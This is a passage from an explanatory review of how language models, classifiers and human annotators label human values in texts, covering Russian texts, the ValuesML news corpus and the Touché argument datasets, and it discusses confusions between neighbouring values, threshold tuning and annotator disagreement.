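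The most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, makes most of the eight confusions comparatively rarely, which suggests that they are avoidable on these texts. The models named here are fairly small, with about 8 to 26 billion parameters where the name gives a size, so much larger models may well do better. Some of the variation could also come from how well each model understands Russian, but with texts in only one language, the study can't separate that from how well the model understands values.

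### What the errors do to a value profile

Researchers often label many texts and then report how common each value is, for example to describe a community or a newspaper. Labeling errors matter less here if they cancel out. Chetvergov and colleagues check whether they do for the four higher-order groups of values, counting Hedonism under Openness to Change.

| Group | Reference labels | Models' answers | Difference in points |
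| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness to Change | 30.1% | 35.0% | +4.91 |
| Self-Enhancement | 20.0% | 19.8% | −0.14 |
| Conservation | 29.9% | 26.9% | −3.00 |
| Self-Transcendence | 20.0% | 18.2% | −1.78 |

The models overestimated Openness to Change in the collection as a whole. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) report that a classifier for Russian-language posts on the social network VKontakte also overestimates it. Unlike the models here, that classifier can assign several values to one post, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

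The models mostly make near misses, but 55.5% of their wrong answers put a text in the wrong group. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine values, about 82% would do so. Counting Hedonism under Self-Enhancement would change the 55.5%, because the roughly 650 errors between Stimulation and Hedonism would then count as wrong-group errors, and Hedonism's confusions with Achievement and Power no longer would.

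Chetvergov and colleagues warn that local confusions can bias a profile of the groups. But the five confusions in the earlier table all stay within a group. Universalism→Benevolence, the largest of them, doesn't change the share of Self-Transcendence. The shift towards Openness must therefore come from other errors. Two of the eight confusions could contribute. Security→Power moves texts from Conservation to Self-Enhancement, and Achievement→Self-Direction moves texts from Self-Enhancement to Openness. Together they would lower the share of Conservation and raise that of Openness while leaving Self-Enhancement about the same, which is roughly what the table shows. Less frequent errors probably matter too.

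Confusion between neighbouring values badly distorts profiles of the ten separate values. If 750 of 1,000 petitions expressed Universalism and 250 expressed Benevolence, then at the study's average rates the models would label about 364 as Universalism, 426 as Benevolence and 210 as other values. A reader would conclude that the petitioners cared more about people close to them than about humanity, when three times as many petitions expressed concern for humanity.

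The 4.91-point shift cannot be subtracted as a correction in other collections, because real collections rarely contain equal numbers of texts for each value. If a collection has few Conservation texts, few can be mistakenly assigned to other values. The researchers present the shift as an estimate based on the errors they observed, and call for studies of models in actual use.

### How far the reference labels can be trusted

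All of these results depend on labels that language models proposed. If ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini both mislabeled a text about universal rights as Benevolence, the text would enter the set with that label, and a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct. If only one of them mislabeled it, the text would be excluded. This selection is therefore more likely to hide some Universalism→Benevolence errors than to create them.

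It also favours clear cases, because a text on which two quite different models agree is probably easier than an average one, as Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge. The models would probably make more errors on ordinary writing, and perhaps different kinds of errors. The source of the texts seems to matter little. The models did better on the examples from *TAPE*, but after controls the difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence that the source matters (an odds ratio of 1.76, with an interval from 0.88 to 3.54).

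The human labels provide a partial check on the models' labels. At least one of the two people chose the reference label for 950 of the 1,000 texts, and both did for 611. The two people chose the same value as each other for only 624 texts, so they agreed on a value other than the reference label for just 13. This is good evidence against widespread, obvious mistakes in the reference labels.

The models' accuracy varies with this human support, but less than one might expect. The first figure below is published, and the other two are calculated from the published averages.

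| People who chose the reference label | Texts | Models' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 611 | 70.6% |
| One | 339 | about 66% |
| Neither | 50 | about 53% |

On the fifty texts where both people rejected the reference label, the tested models still chose it about half the time. That would be strange if the labels were plainly wrong, since the models had nine other values to choose from. The labels may be defensible, and both people may have preferred another value that the text also expresses. Or language models may share a way of reading these texts that people don't. Fifty texts are too few to change the overall results, but they are the place to look for a bias common to models.

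Chetvergov and colleagues address doubts about the labels by repeating the analysis on the 611 texts whose labels both people confirmed. All eight confusions remain, and the models' accuracy ranking hardly changes (its correlation with the ranking on all texts is 0.994). The confusions are therefore very unlikely to come from bad labels alone.

The check is less convincing as evidence that the texts are unambiguous, because people had to choose one main value for each text. Two people can both choose Universalism for the text about the clinic that treats everyone, while also thinking it shows kindness to the patients. The text would then pass the check even though it expresses two values, and a model that answered Benevolence would have picked the less prominent one.

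The check also may not select especially clear texts. Each person disagreed with the reference label on about 22% of texts. If their disagreements were independent, both would have disagreed with the label on about 48 of the 1,000 texts, and they did so on 50. If the set had some very ambiguous texts and many clear ones, the overlap should be larger, because both people would tend to disagree with the label on the same texts. Their disagreements seem to depend more on the reader than on the text. If so, removing 389 texts removes little ambiguity.

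### Names without definitions

The missing definitions are a more basic problem. In everyday speech, benevolence means goodwill towards anyone, not only people one is close to, so a model that takes the word in this sense will label help for strangers as Benevolence. "Universalism" has no comparable everyday use as the name of a motive. If models rely on everyday usage, they should choose Universalism rarely but correctly and Benevolence too often, as they did.

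This can't explain everything. The models used Tradition nearly as rarely as Universalism, even though "tradition" is an ordinary word and the fasting family in the invented example is following a tradition in the ordinary sense too. Schwartz's theory is also widely discussed, so a model might recognize it from a list of exactly these ten names and recall definitions that the prompt didn't include.

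Other researchers have used prompts that remove this difficulty. The prompt in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) briefly defines each value. The definitions distinguish Benevolence, which concerns members of one's own group, from one kind of Universalism, which concerns equality, justice and protection for all people. The model can also assign several values to a text, or none. *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026) compares different prompts and instruction languages for labelling non-English posts.

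Running the same 1,000 texts with and without definitions of the values would show how much of each confusion comes from the values' names. If Universalism→Benevolence fell from 29.5% to, say, 8% while Tradition→Conformity stayed where it was, the first confusion would come largely from the names and the second would need another explanation. Chetvergov and colleagues say that definitions, examples or multi-label instructions might change the boundaries between values. They also suggest prompts that show contrasting examples, and second labels for texts where two values really overlap.

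The human labels could also help show where the one-way errors come from. The two people made 2,000 judgements and disagreed with the reference label in 439. Sorting these disagreements by value and direction would show whether people who know the definitions make the same one-way errors as the models. If they mistook Universalism for Benevolence as often as the models did, there would be about 59 such errors among the 200 human judgements on Universalism texts, which is more than the average of 44 disagreements of all kinds per value. A gap that large between the two directions would be easy to see. If it appeared, missing definitions could not be the main cause, and the texts or the definitions themselves would be more likely causes. If people's errors ran about equally in both directions, the prompt or the models would be more likely causes. The check on the 611 confirmed texts can't distinguish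 between these possibilities, because it includes only the texts on which both people agreed with the reference label.

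## Nineteen values in news and manifesto sentences

In the Russian collection, every text expressed a value and each value had 100 texts. In the ValuesML corpus, a large collection of news and manifesto sentences, about half the sentences express no value, and the most common value occurs almost forty times as often as the rarest. A classifier can therefore make mistakes without confusing two values, by missing a value or by finding one where there is none.

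### How experts labelled the corpus

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 74,231 sentences from 2,354 news articles and 294 manifesto excerpts in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work from May 2023 to April 2024 and recruited 66 annotators with research experience in values. The head of each language group picked news articles that looked likely to express values, so the corpus can't show how common each value is in newspapers generally.

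The annotators studied a guide, then practised on flashcards, each showing a sentence and some candidate values. The teams used the hardest cards, which had several plausible answers, to work out shared rules. Finally, everyone labelled the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address, and compared results.

In the main task, annotators highlighted a stretch of text, assigned it one or more of the nineteen values, and marked whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. Their trainers encouraged them to choose the dominant value when in doubt and to prefer what a text states over what it implies. As a result, sentences that express any value have only about 1.1 on average.

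Two experts read 82% of the texts, and a single expert read 12%. If two experts gave the same words the same labels, those labels were kept. If they disagreed, one of 21 curators chose a label, moved the boundaries of the highlighted text, or dropped the annotation. Text that nobody had highlighted counted as expressing no value, so a classifier that finds a value the annotators overlooked is marked wrong.

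### What the experts disagreed about

Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement before curation, and only where two annotators had highlighted largely the same words. This excludes cases in which one annotator saw a value and the other saw none. The remaining disagreements are mostly about which value a passage expresses, so they help show which values get confused.

Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486 for the nineteen values and 0.546 for the ten. For the nineteen, it ranged from 0.340 in the German group to 0.680 in the Greek group. The researchers cite 0.667 as a common minimum and attribute the lower figures to how much interpretation the task requires.

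If each label was about as common before curation as in the finished corpus, the two overall alphas imply that two experts who highlighted the same words chose different values roughly 47% of the time on the list of nineteen and 39% on the list of ten. The difference of 8 points comes from disagreements within one of the ten values, such as Security: personal against Security: societal. These confusions between closely related values make up about a sixth of all disagreements, more than the 6% expected by chance. The rest are between different values on the list of ten.

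The article gives examples of these disagreements but doesn't count how many involve each pair of values. In one example, from a text about relaxing the licensing tests for American school bus drivers, an annotator highlighted a clause about getting children to school safely and chose Universalism: concern. Another highlighted the whole sentence, which also mentions tests that are critical to safety, and chose Security: societal. Under Touché's definitions, both values can involve protecting people, but Security: societal applies if the motive is to prevent a danger, and Universalism: concern applies if it is to help the vulnerable. A safe ride to school does both, and the sentence doesn't state a motive. The annotators may also have disagreed because they highlighted different amounts of text.

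The team also compared similar passages across languages. German annotators labeled Turkey's wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian presidents together as Universalism: tolerance, which includes caring about peace and harmony. Greek annotators labeled an American call for Turkey to ease tensions as Conformity: interpersonal, which is about not upsetting others. The sentences differ, so neither label is necessarily wrong, but the language groups may have settled on different conventions for diplomacy.

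The annotators' own values were only weakly and unsystematically associated with their labels. Epstein and colleagues found a stronger link among ordinary readers, so training may reduce how much people project their values onto a text.

### Nineteen yes-or-no decisions

Yeste and Rosso trained classifiers on an English version of the corpus, in which 86% of the sentences are machine translations. Their main classifier uses DeBERTa-base, a fairly small language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. The model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a final layer uses that list to compute a probability for each of the nineteen values. The classifier assigns each value whose probability reaches a threshold. The researchers trained it on 44,758 sentences, chose the threshold on another 14,904, and tested it on the remaining 14,569.

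Lowering the classifier's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.30 raised its macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315. Tuning the threshold in the same way raised the score of RoBERTa-base, a similar model, from 0.267 to 0.309.

At the default threshold of 0.5, a sentence can contain strong evidence of a rare value and still not get the label, because the value's base rate is so low. Only 107 of the training sentences (0.24%) express Humility, while 8.95% express Security: societal. The wording of a sentence has to raise the odds of Humility about 417-fold for its probability to reach 0.5, compared with about 10-fold for Security: societal. With a threshold of 0.30, the required increases fall to about 179-fold and 4-fold.

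A lower threshold also suits the way F1 works. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels assigned + labels in the reference)

Assigning one more label that has a probability p of being correct adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore be best only for a perfect classifier. For a value with an F1 of 0.4, any label with a probability above 0.2 is worth assigning, if the probabilities are accurate.

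The best macro-F1 Yeste and Rosso could get on a single 8 GB graphics card was 0.332, from averaging the probabilities of three DeBERTa classifiers. One used the sentence alone, one used it with counts of words from psychological categories, and one used it with the two preceding sentences and their values. They compare their result with 0.28, which they give as the best official English score in the 2024 competition. But the best run in Touché's 2024 results, from a larger model, has a macro-F1 of about 0.36 when calculated in the same way.

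The researchers also prompted four general-purpose language models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The best reached a macro-F1 of only 0.238, though much larger or newer models may do far better. Three of the four did better when the prompt included a one-line definition of each value. On the validation sentences, Ministral 8B rose from 0.106 to 0.177 and Gemma 2 9B from 0.184 to 0.215, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.091 to 0.068. This somewhat supports the suspicion that missing definitions caused some of the errors on the Russian texts. However, the prompts differed in other wording too, and macro-F1 can't show which confusions became rarer.

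### Rare values with distinctive words

Common values are generally easier to detect, though there are exceptions. Across the nineteen values, the correlation between a value's prevalence and its F1 is 0.59 for the single classifier with the tuned threshold. The six values found in more than 4% of test sentences have an average F1 of 0.402, and the eight found in less than 2% average 0.238.

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
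| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-Direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

Universalism: nature and Tradition are the two best-detected values. Yeste and Rosso attribute this to the vocabulary of the sentences that express them. Sentences about protecting nature tend to mention the environment, climate or conservation, and sentences about tradition tend to mention religion, customs or heritage. A classifier can learn such words from relatively few examples. Self-Direction: action, the freedom to decide what one does, has no such vocabulary, because people can make their own decisions about anything.

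F1 depends on more than a value's prevalence. Tradition and Conformity: interpersonal have almost the same number of test sentences (197 and 195), and Conformity: interpersonal has slightly more training sentences, yet the F1 for Tradition is three times as high.

The researchers didn't test the vocabulary explanation directly, for example by removing the telling words and checking whether the scores fell, but there is some indirect support for it. Giving the classifier extra information about word categories raised macro-F1 by at most 0.005 on average, which is within the random variation between training runs. This would be expected if the classifier had already learned the useful words. The ranking was also similar for other models in the 2024 competition, where the best run had an F1 of 0.63 for Universalism: nature and 0.27 for Self-Direction: action.

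Words typical of a value can also mislead. According to Touché, mentions of budgets, costs or growth count as Power: resources only if they are an important part of the reasoning behind a decision. Political news mentions money constantly, so a classifier that relied on these words would assign the value too often.

Vocabulary may also explain why Tradition scores so high here, even though the language models recognized it in only 60.5% of the Russian texts about it. A news report on a religious festival will probably name the religion, while a short description of a family doing what their grandparents did may contain no such word. Those models also had no labelled examples to learn from.

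According to Yeste and Rosso, more labelled examples would plausibly improve detection of Humility, but detection of Self-Direction: action seems limited by how people express it. Humility's F1 of 0.021 is about what the classifier would get from one correct detection in three training runs.

### Missed values and confused values

A low F1 can come from missed values as well as from confused ones. For example, the invented sentence "Patients should be free to choose their own doctor" could have Self-Direction: action as its reference label. A classifier could miss that value by assigning none, or confuse it with another by assigning Achievement instead.

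Even detecting whether a sentence expresses any value is difficult. Yeste and Rosso trained a separate classifier for this and got an F1 of about 0.73, which they consider reliable. But about 51% of the test sentences express a value, so a classifier that labeled every sentence as expressing one would get 0.67.

Annotators may also differ in what they notice. In the test set, 28.3% of the sentences from English sources are labelled with at least one value, compared with 54.4% of the translated sentences. The English articles may express fewer values, or the English group may have been less likely to label them. Scharfbillig and colleagues mention both media content and annotator sensitivity as possible reasons for differences between languages.

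Yeste and Rosso counted how often their best system substituted a wrong value for a missed one in its test answers. They then checked whether, across all 171 pairs, values closer on the circle were confused more often. In the raw counts, closer values were barely more likely to be confused (ρ = −0.10, p = 0.18). After the correction for prevalence, there was a weak relation (ρ = −0.18, p = 0.02).

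A correlation of −0.18 means distance on the circle accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the pairs' ranks. The p-value is probably too low. It matches the result of the standard formula, which treats the pairs as independent, but each value appears in 18 of them.

The relation was much stronger in the Russian study, where half of all errors were confusions with a neighbouring value, twice as many as the null model predicted. Part of the difference may come from the method. Some substitutions pair two errors only because they occurred in the same sentence, and these pairs weaken any measured effect of distance.

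After the correction, the ten most closely associated pairs are 3.3 steps apart on average, compared with 5.0 by chance (p = 0.018). Yeste and Rosso name three of them:

- Stimulation and Hedonism
- Conformity: interpersonal and Humility
- Universalism: concern and Universalism: tolerance

The values in each of these pairs are only one or two steps apart. The other seven pairs must therefore average a little over four steps, which is not much closer than we would expect by chance. These data do show confusion between neighbouring values, but much of the confusion is between values that are further apart.

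The published counts combine both directions of error, but for Humility we can make a good guess at the direction. The classifiers almost never assign Humility, so nearly all of its substitutions must be cases in which they missed Humility and added another value. This is the only reason that its confusion with Conformity: interpersonal is almost entirely one-way. The evidence for that confusion is also very limited, since only 31 test sentences express Humility.

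The researchers also mention trouble separating Self-Direction: action from Achievement. These values are three steps apart, and the language models often mistook Achievement for Self-Direction in the Russian texts as well. Since the two collections are so different, the confusion is unlikely to be caused by the particular texts in one of them. It arises possibly because people often succeed by acting independently, so a text can easily mention both.

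### Sentences that fit both Security and Conformity

Another invented example is "Police will fine anyone who enters the flood zone before engineers have declared it safe." It is about protecting the public, which fits Security: societal, and about obeying an official order, which fits Conformity: rules. Yeste and Rosso report that the classifier often assigns both values to sentences like this, while the reference may contain only one. They consider many such answers defensible.

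The reference labels probably understate how often the two values occur together. Scharfbillig and colleagues report that sentences with a Security label have a Conformity label only 0.49 times as often as sentences in general. By my estimate from the published totals, that is about 300 sentences in the whole corpus. It would be strange if news about public safety really mentioned rules less often than other news does. The instruction to choose a dominant value is a more likely reason, especially since most other pairs of values also co-occur less often than chance predicts. (The clearest exception is Tradition and Hedonism, at 2.41 times, because people enjoy themselves at traditional festivals.)

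If the classifier assigns both values to a sentence and the reference has only one of them, the classifier has added a value but missed none, so the substitution count is zero. The extra value lowers precision but doesn't appear in the confusion analysis.

The threshold can even determine whether the same overlap looks like a one-way confusion. Suppose the curators labeled 100 sentences much like the one about the flood zone, 55 as Security: societal and 45 as Conformity: rules. The classifier has learned to give each sentence a probability of 0.55 for the first label and 0.45 for the second.

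| Threshold | Values assigned to each sentence | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Conformity→Security | Security→Conformity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Security | 55 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.29 | Both | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The default threshold turns a slight majority in the curators' choices into a confusion that goes in only one direction, and the lower threshold removes that confusion. A single-choice task works like the upper row because it allows only one answer.

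### Filtering by group first

If close values are hard to tell apart, it might help to identify the higher-order group first, such as Conservation, and then choose among its values. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests this idea on the same corpus. It uses the four usual groups and four broader categories that each cover roughly half of the circle: Growth, Self-Protection, Social Focus and Personal Focus.

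The table shows how well their classifiers detected these categories in the test sentences, averaged over each pair of opposites. For the last column, a filter first removed the sentences in which it found no value.

| Opposites | Basic classifier, threshold 0.5 | Best classifier | With a filter for any value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth and Self-Protection | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social Focus and Personal Focus | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
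| Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Openness to Change and Conservation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Even these broad categories are hard to detect. Openness to Change, which occurs in about 8% of sentences, has an F1 of 0.34, and Conservation, which occurs in about 20%, has 0.50. Tuning thresholds raised the basic classifier only from 0.41 to 0.43, although the researchers credit it with the large improvement for Social Focus and Personal Focus. The classifier that reached 0.57 also used additional word and name features.

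The filter made almost no difference on the test set, although on the validation set it had appeared to raise the score for Growth and Self-Protection from 0.58 to 0.77. Yeste and Rosso warn that a component can do well on a restricted part of a task without improving the final result.

Using the groups themselves as a strict filter didn't consistently improve detection of the nineteen values either. Such a filter blocks every value in a group that the classifier considers absent. If it wrongly rules out Conservation, the system can no longer assign Security, however clear the evidence for Security is. Recall for a value can therefore never rise above what the system would achieve without the filter:

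recall with filter ≤ recall without filter × share of correct detections that the filter lets through

If a classifier finds 50% of the Security sentences and the group filter keeps 80% of those, recall drops to 40%. If a second filter, which checks whether the sentence expresses any value, keeps 90% of the rest, recall drops to 36%. Strict filters can still raise F1 if they remove enough wrong labels, but in these experiments they didn't do so reliably. In the earlier study, Yeste and Rosso compared two classifiers with the same features, and the one with a filter for any value had a macro-F1 of 0.302, against 0.316 for the one without.

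A group filter is also poorly suited to separating close values. It could stop a classifier from mistaking Security for Stimulation, because those values belong to different groups. But Universalism: concern and Universalism: tolerance are both in Self-Transcendence, so even when the filter detects the group correctly, the classifier still has to choose between them. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the groups are more useful as guidance for a classifier than as a strict rule about which values it may assign.

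## Values behind arguments

A news sentence usually describes something that a value is about, such as a fire or an election. An argument gives a reason for doing something, and the value that makes the reason count is often unstated. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. This argument may persuade people who care about proper behaviour or people who want to live in a safe country, but it names neither value. The reader has to infer the value, and more than one will often fit.

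### One argument and its five labels

Each argument in the 2023 competition has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance, which records whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. One sample argument favours abolishing three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences after a third conviction. Its premise is that these laws can lock young people away for life without a chance to straighten out their lives. The dataset labels it with five of the twenty value categories. The second column shows the parts of Touché's descriptions that might justify each label.

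| Label | Possible link to the premise |
| --- | --- |
| Benevolence: caring | Includes forgiveness and second chances |
| Achievement | Includes ambition and success, which prison rules out |
| Face | Includes rebuilding a reputation |
| Universalism: tolerance | Includes accepting people who are different |
| Universalism: objectivity | Includes weighing a case rationally |

The first link is easy to see, but the last is harder. Universalism: concern is missing from the labels, although its description covers justice and protection of the weak. The next sample argument is that public defenders should be mandatory because some people can't afford a lawyer, and its only label is Universalism: concern. Both arguments are about fair treatment in criminal courts, but they share no labels.

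A reader who gave the first argument only the label Universalism: concern would miss five values and add one. Yeste and Rosso's method would count five substitutions, including Benevolence: caring→Universalism: concern. But this reader may have understood the argument. The taxonomy puts second chances under Benevolence: caring, even when they go to strangers, and someone who sees them as a matter of justice will look under Universalism: concern instead.

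### Fifty-four questions about each argument

Kiesel and colleagues started from Schwartz's nineteen values and the more specific survey items behind them. They compared these with three other lists of values and added nine items. The resulting list has 54 specific values, such as "have good health" and "be forgiving", in twenty categories. The twentieth category, Universalism: objectivity, covers being logical and having an objective view.

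Their first dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, has 5,270 arguments, of which 5,020 come from an American collection and the rest from African, Chinese and Indian sources. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes its expansion to 9,324 arguments, with new material from a European citizens' forum, a collection of Islamic religious texts and *The New York Times*.

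For the first dataset, crowd workers in the United States imagined someone making the argument and then being asked, "Why is that good?" For each of the 54 values, they decided whether the person might answer that it is good to have or do that thing. Workers were told that one to five values was typical and were discouraged from choosing more than ten. At least three people labeled each argument. A program called MACE, which gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable, then combined their answers separately for each value. If an argument received a specific value, it automatically received the category above that value too.

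Because of the word "might", two people can understand an argument in the same way and still differ in how plausible a justification has to be before they say yes. If a cautious person marks two values and a generous one marks the same two plus five more, the data contain five disagreements.

The annotators also worked fast. They averaged two minutes and forty seconds per argument, including reading time, or about three seconds per question.

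Agreement averaged 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha) over the 54 values. For a value that annotators assign to 10% of arguments, that alpha means that when one annotator marks it, another does too about 54% of the time. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and say that annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

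### Why co-occurrence is not confusion

Most arguments in the dataset are labeled with more than one value category. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), the overview of the competition, reports at least two categories for between 88% and 92% of the main arguments, compared with 41% of the arguments from *The New York Times* and 33% of the arguments from the religious texts.

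The share of arguments in each category can be calculated from the F1 score of a baseline that assigns every category to every argument. For each category, the baseline's recall is 1 and its precision is the share p of arguments with that category, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Solving for p on the main test set gives about 37% for Universalism: concern and 34% for Security: personal. The twenty shares add up to about three categories per argument, far more than in the ValuesML corpus, where sentences that express any value have about 1.1.

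Categories this common will often appear together by chance. If Security: personal and Universalism: concern were statistically independent, both would still appear in about 13% of the test arguments, or roughly 200.

Even values from opposite halves of the circle often appear together. On the American test arguments from 2022, the same baseline has an average precision of 0.85 for Personal Focus and Social Focus. The shares of arguments with each label therefore add up to 170%, which means at least 70% of the arguments have both. One African argument in the dataset says that a lockdown was too strict because its economic effects fell hardest on the most vulnerable. Its labels include having a comfortable life and having equality. Both fit, because the argument is about the unequal loss of comfort.

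Two values co-occur when one reader finds both in a text. Detecting confusion between them requires comparing one reader's labels with another's or with the reference label.

| First reader | Second reader | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and Universalism | Security and Universalism | Both values occur, and the readers agree |
| Security only | Universalism only | The readers may have confused the two |
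| Security and Universalism | Security only | One reader missed a value, or the other added one |

Confusion between two values and their co-occurrence can exclude each other. If every reader assigns only one value per text, readers may often confuse the two values, but the values can't co-occur. The values always co-occur and are never confused if every reader finds both in every text.

Combining annotators' labels can blur the distinction. Suppose the first annotator marks only Security, the second marks only Universalism, and the third marks both. Each value has two votes out of three, so a majority vote assigns both. The dataset then shows the two values occurring together, although only one annotator marked both. MACE can depart from the majority, but it also decides on each value separately, so it can produce a similar result.

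Conversely, when a task lets readers choose only one value, two values that appear together can look as if readers are confusing them, as with the school prayer argument. Some pairs that often appear together may also be easy to confuse, but showing this requires each reader's separate answers.

### The 2023 competition

Thirty-nine teams entered the competition, most of them named after ethicists. The winning team, Adam Smith, averaged the predictions of twelve models and reached an overall F1 of 0.56. A standard BERT model, an older and fairly small language model, reached 0.42, and a baseline that assigns every value to every argument reached 0.26.

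The table shows the best score by any team for some of the categories, with shares calculated from the baseline.

| Category | Share of test arguments | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.87 |
| Security: personal | 34% | 0.80 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.78 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.69 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 12% | 0.46 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 10% | 0.43 |
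| Humility | 5% | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 2% | 0.39 |

Stimulation and Face also peaked at 0.39. Rarity explains part of these low scores, but Universalism: tolerance is three times as common as Conformity: interpersonal, yet much harder to detect. As in the news corpus, Universalism: nature scored highest, probably because arguments about nature use distinctive words.

Conformity: interpersonal had a far higher F1 here than in the news corpus, where it was 0.151. The difference may come more from the choice of topics than from arguments in general. About 80% of the main test arguments address ten conclusions, so a single debate about, say, offensive speech could supply most of the examples of a rare category. The organizers kept all arguments with the same conclusion in the same part of the data, which prevents systems from memorizing a topic but doesn't make the test topics more varied.

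These scores don't show which categories the systems confused. In *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, for example, Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023) analyse their system's errors by category but not by pair of categories. Their system is still useful as a test of whether definitions help. They paired each premise with statements such as "It is important to have a good time", trained BERT to judge whether the premise implied the statement, and averaged the answers for each category.

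With statements based on the annotators' instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.39 to as much as 0.45. Stimulation, Face and Humility improved in both versions of this system, while Security: personal fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Definitions may help most with categories that have few examples to learn from. But Fang and colleagues also tuned the threshold for assigning a category, and in Yeste and Rosso's experiments tuning alone produced gains of 0.03 to 0.04.

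### Which values and arguments divide readers

Combined labels hide disagreement, so Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, examined the individual annotators' answers. One of their examples is an argument that a multi-party system would bring new and fresh ideas to the forefront. One annotator chose Universalism, and another chose Achievement and Security: personal. The researchers suggest that the first was thinking of equal opportunities for everyone, and the second of a system that solves problems more effectively and so makes citizens safer. The two annotators seem to have filled in different unstated reasons for the argument rather than confused the definitions of the values.

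The study uses four of the 39 annotators, chosen because they had labelled the most arguments in common, and eight frequent categories. It counts an argument as subjective for a category if at least one of the four gave a different answer from the others. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa, by the usual verbal scale) varied between categories:

- Fair: Achievement, Security: societal and Universalism: concern
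- Moderate: Power: resources, Security: personal and Benevolence: caring
- Substantial: Benevolence: dependability

Homayounirad and colleagues argue that Achievement divides readers more than Universalism does because it depends more on personal goals and experience. The kappa values don't support this contrast, since both categories are in the lowest group. Universalism: concern may show fewer disagreements only because these annotators used it less.

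The agreement figures may be attached to the wrong categories. According to the paper, the four annotators marked Benevolence: caring 3,613 times and Universalism: concern only 1,669 times, but in the combined labels for the main test set, Universalism: concern is more common, at 37% against 21%. In a sample of the data, three annotators all give an argument for police entrapment the category that the paper's numbering identifies as Achievement, where one might expect Security: societal. The four annotators may have had unusual habits, and Achievement includes being effective, but an error in the numbering would also explain both oddities.

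The researchers then tried to predict from an argument's text whether annotators would disagree. In one approach, models predicted each annotator's labels, and the researchers checked whether the predictions differed. In the other, a model predicted disagreement directly.

| Method | Average F1 for finding disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting each annotator's labels | 0.25–0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
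| Direct prediction with BERT | 0.65–0.71 |
| Direct prediction with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 |

If the last two rows are right, disagreement is concentrated in arguments that a model can recognize. Disagreement caused only by carelessness would be spread more evenly and would be hard to predict from the text.

This evidence may be flawed, though. For direct prediction, the researchers balanced the data by adding machine-made paraphrases of sentences from the smaller class, usually the arguments with disagreement. If the test data also contained paraphrases, a model might score well by recognizing the paraphrasing program's style. Two results fit this explanation. Random guessing has a precision of 0.53, which suggests that the test data were also balanced. And Llama did best on the categories with the least disagreement (ρ = −0.97), which would have needed the most paraphrases. Homayounirad and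 colleagues suggest instead that the models learned the simpler examples too closely and did worse on subtle ones. Testing the models only on original arguments would show which explanation is right.

### Predicting how one person reads a text

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) examines 50 short comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices in a survey on energy policy. Five computer science students labelled the comments using the 54 specific values, which the researchers then grouped into the twenty categories. The students also recorded each comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic, the four dimensions that SEAT stands for.

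The students largely agreed about what a resident was discussing (Fleiss' kappa 0.514), but their agreement about which value was behind it was barely better than chance (0.014). The low agreement on values was partly by design, because the students were told that their judgements were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. The result is therefore weak evidence of how closely readers could agree if they tried to.

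The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to predict each student's value labels. With only the comment and the list of values, the model reached an average F1 of 0.217. When the prompt also included the student's labels on all four other dimensions, for that comment and nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.351. Individual scores here ranged from 0.291 to 0.444. Adding only one of the four dimensions improved the average little or not at all.

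Dobrinoiu and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that the model can detect how an individual understands values. But a summary of the argument and a list of emotions also give the model information about the comment itself, whoever wrote them. These explanations could be tested by giving the model one student's notes and asking it to predict another student's values. If the predictions were just as good, the gain would be coming from information about the comment rather than about the individual student.

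### Noise or legitimate readings

Kiesel and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a quality problem to reduce with better training and remove by combining answers. The two papers from 2025 treat much of it as information, because people can reasonably find different values behind the same argument.

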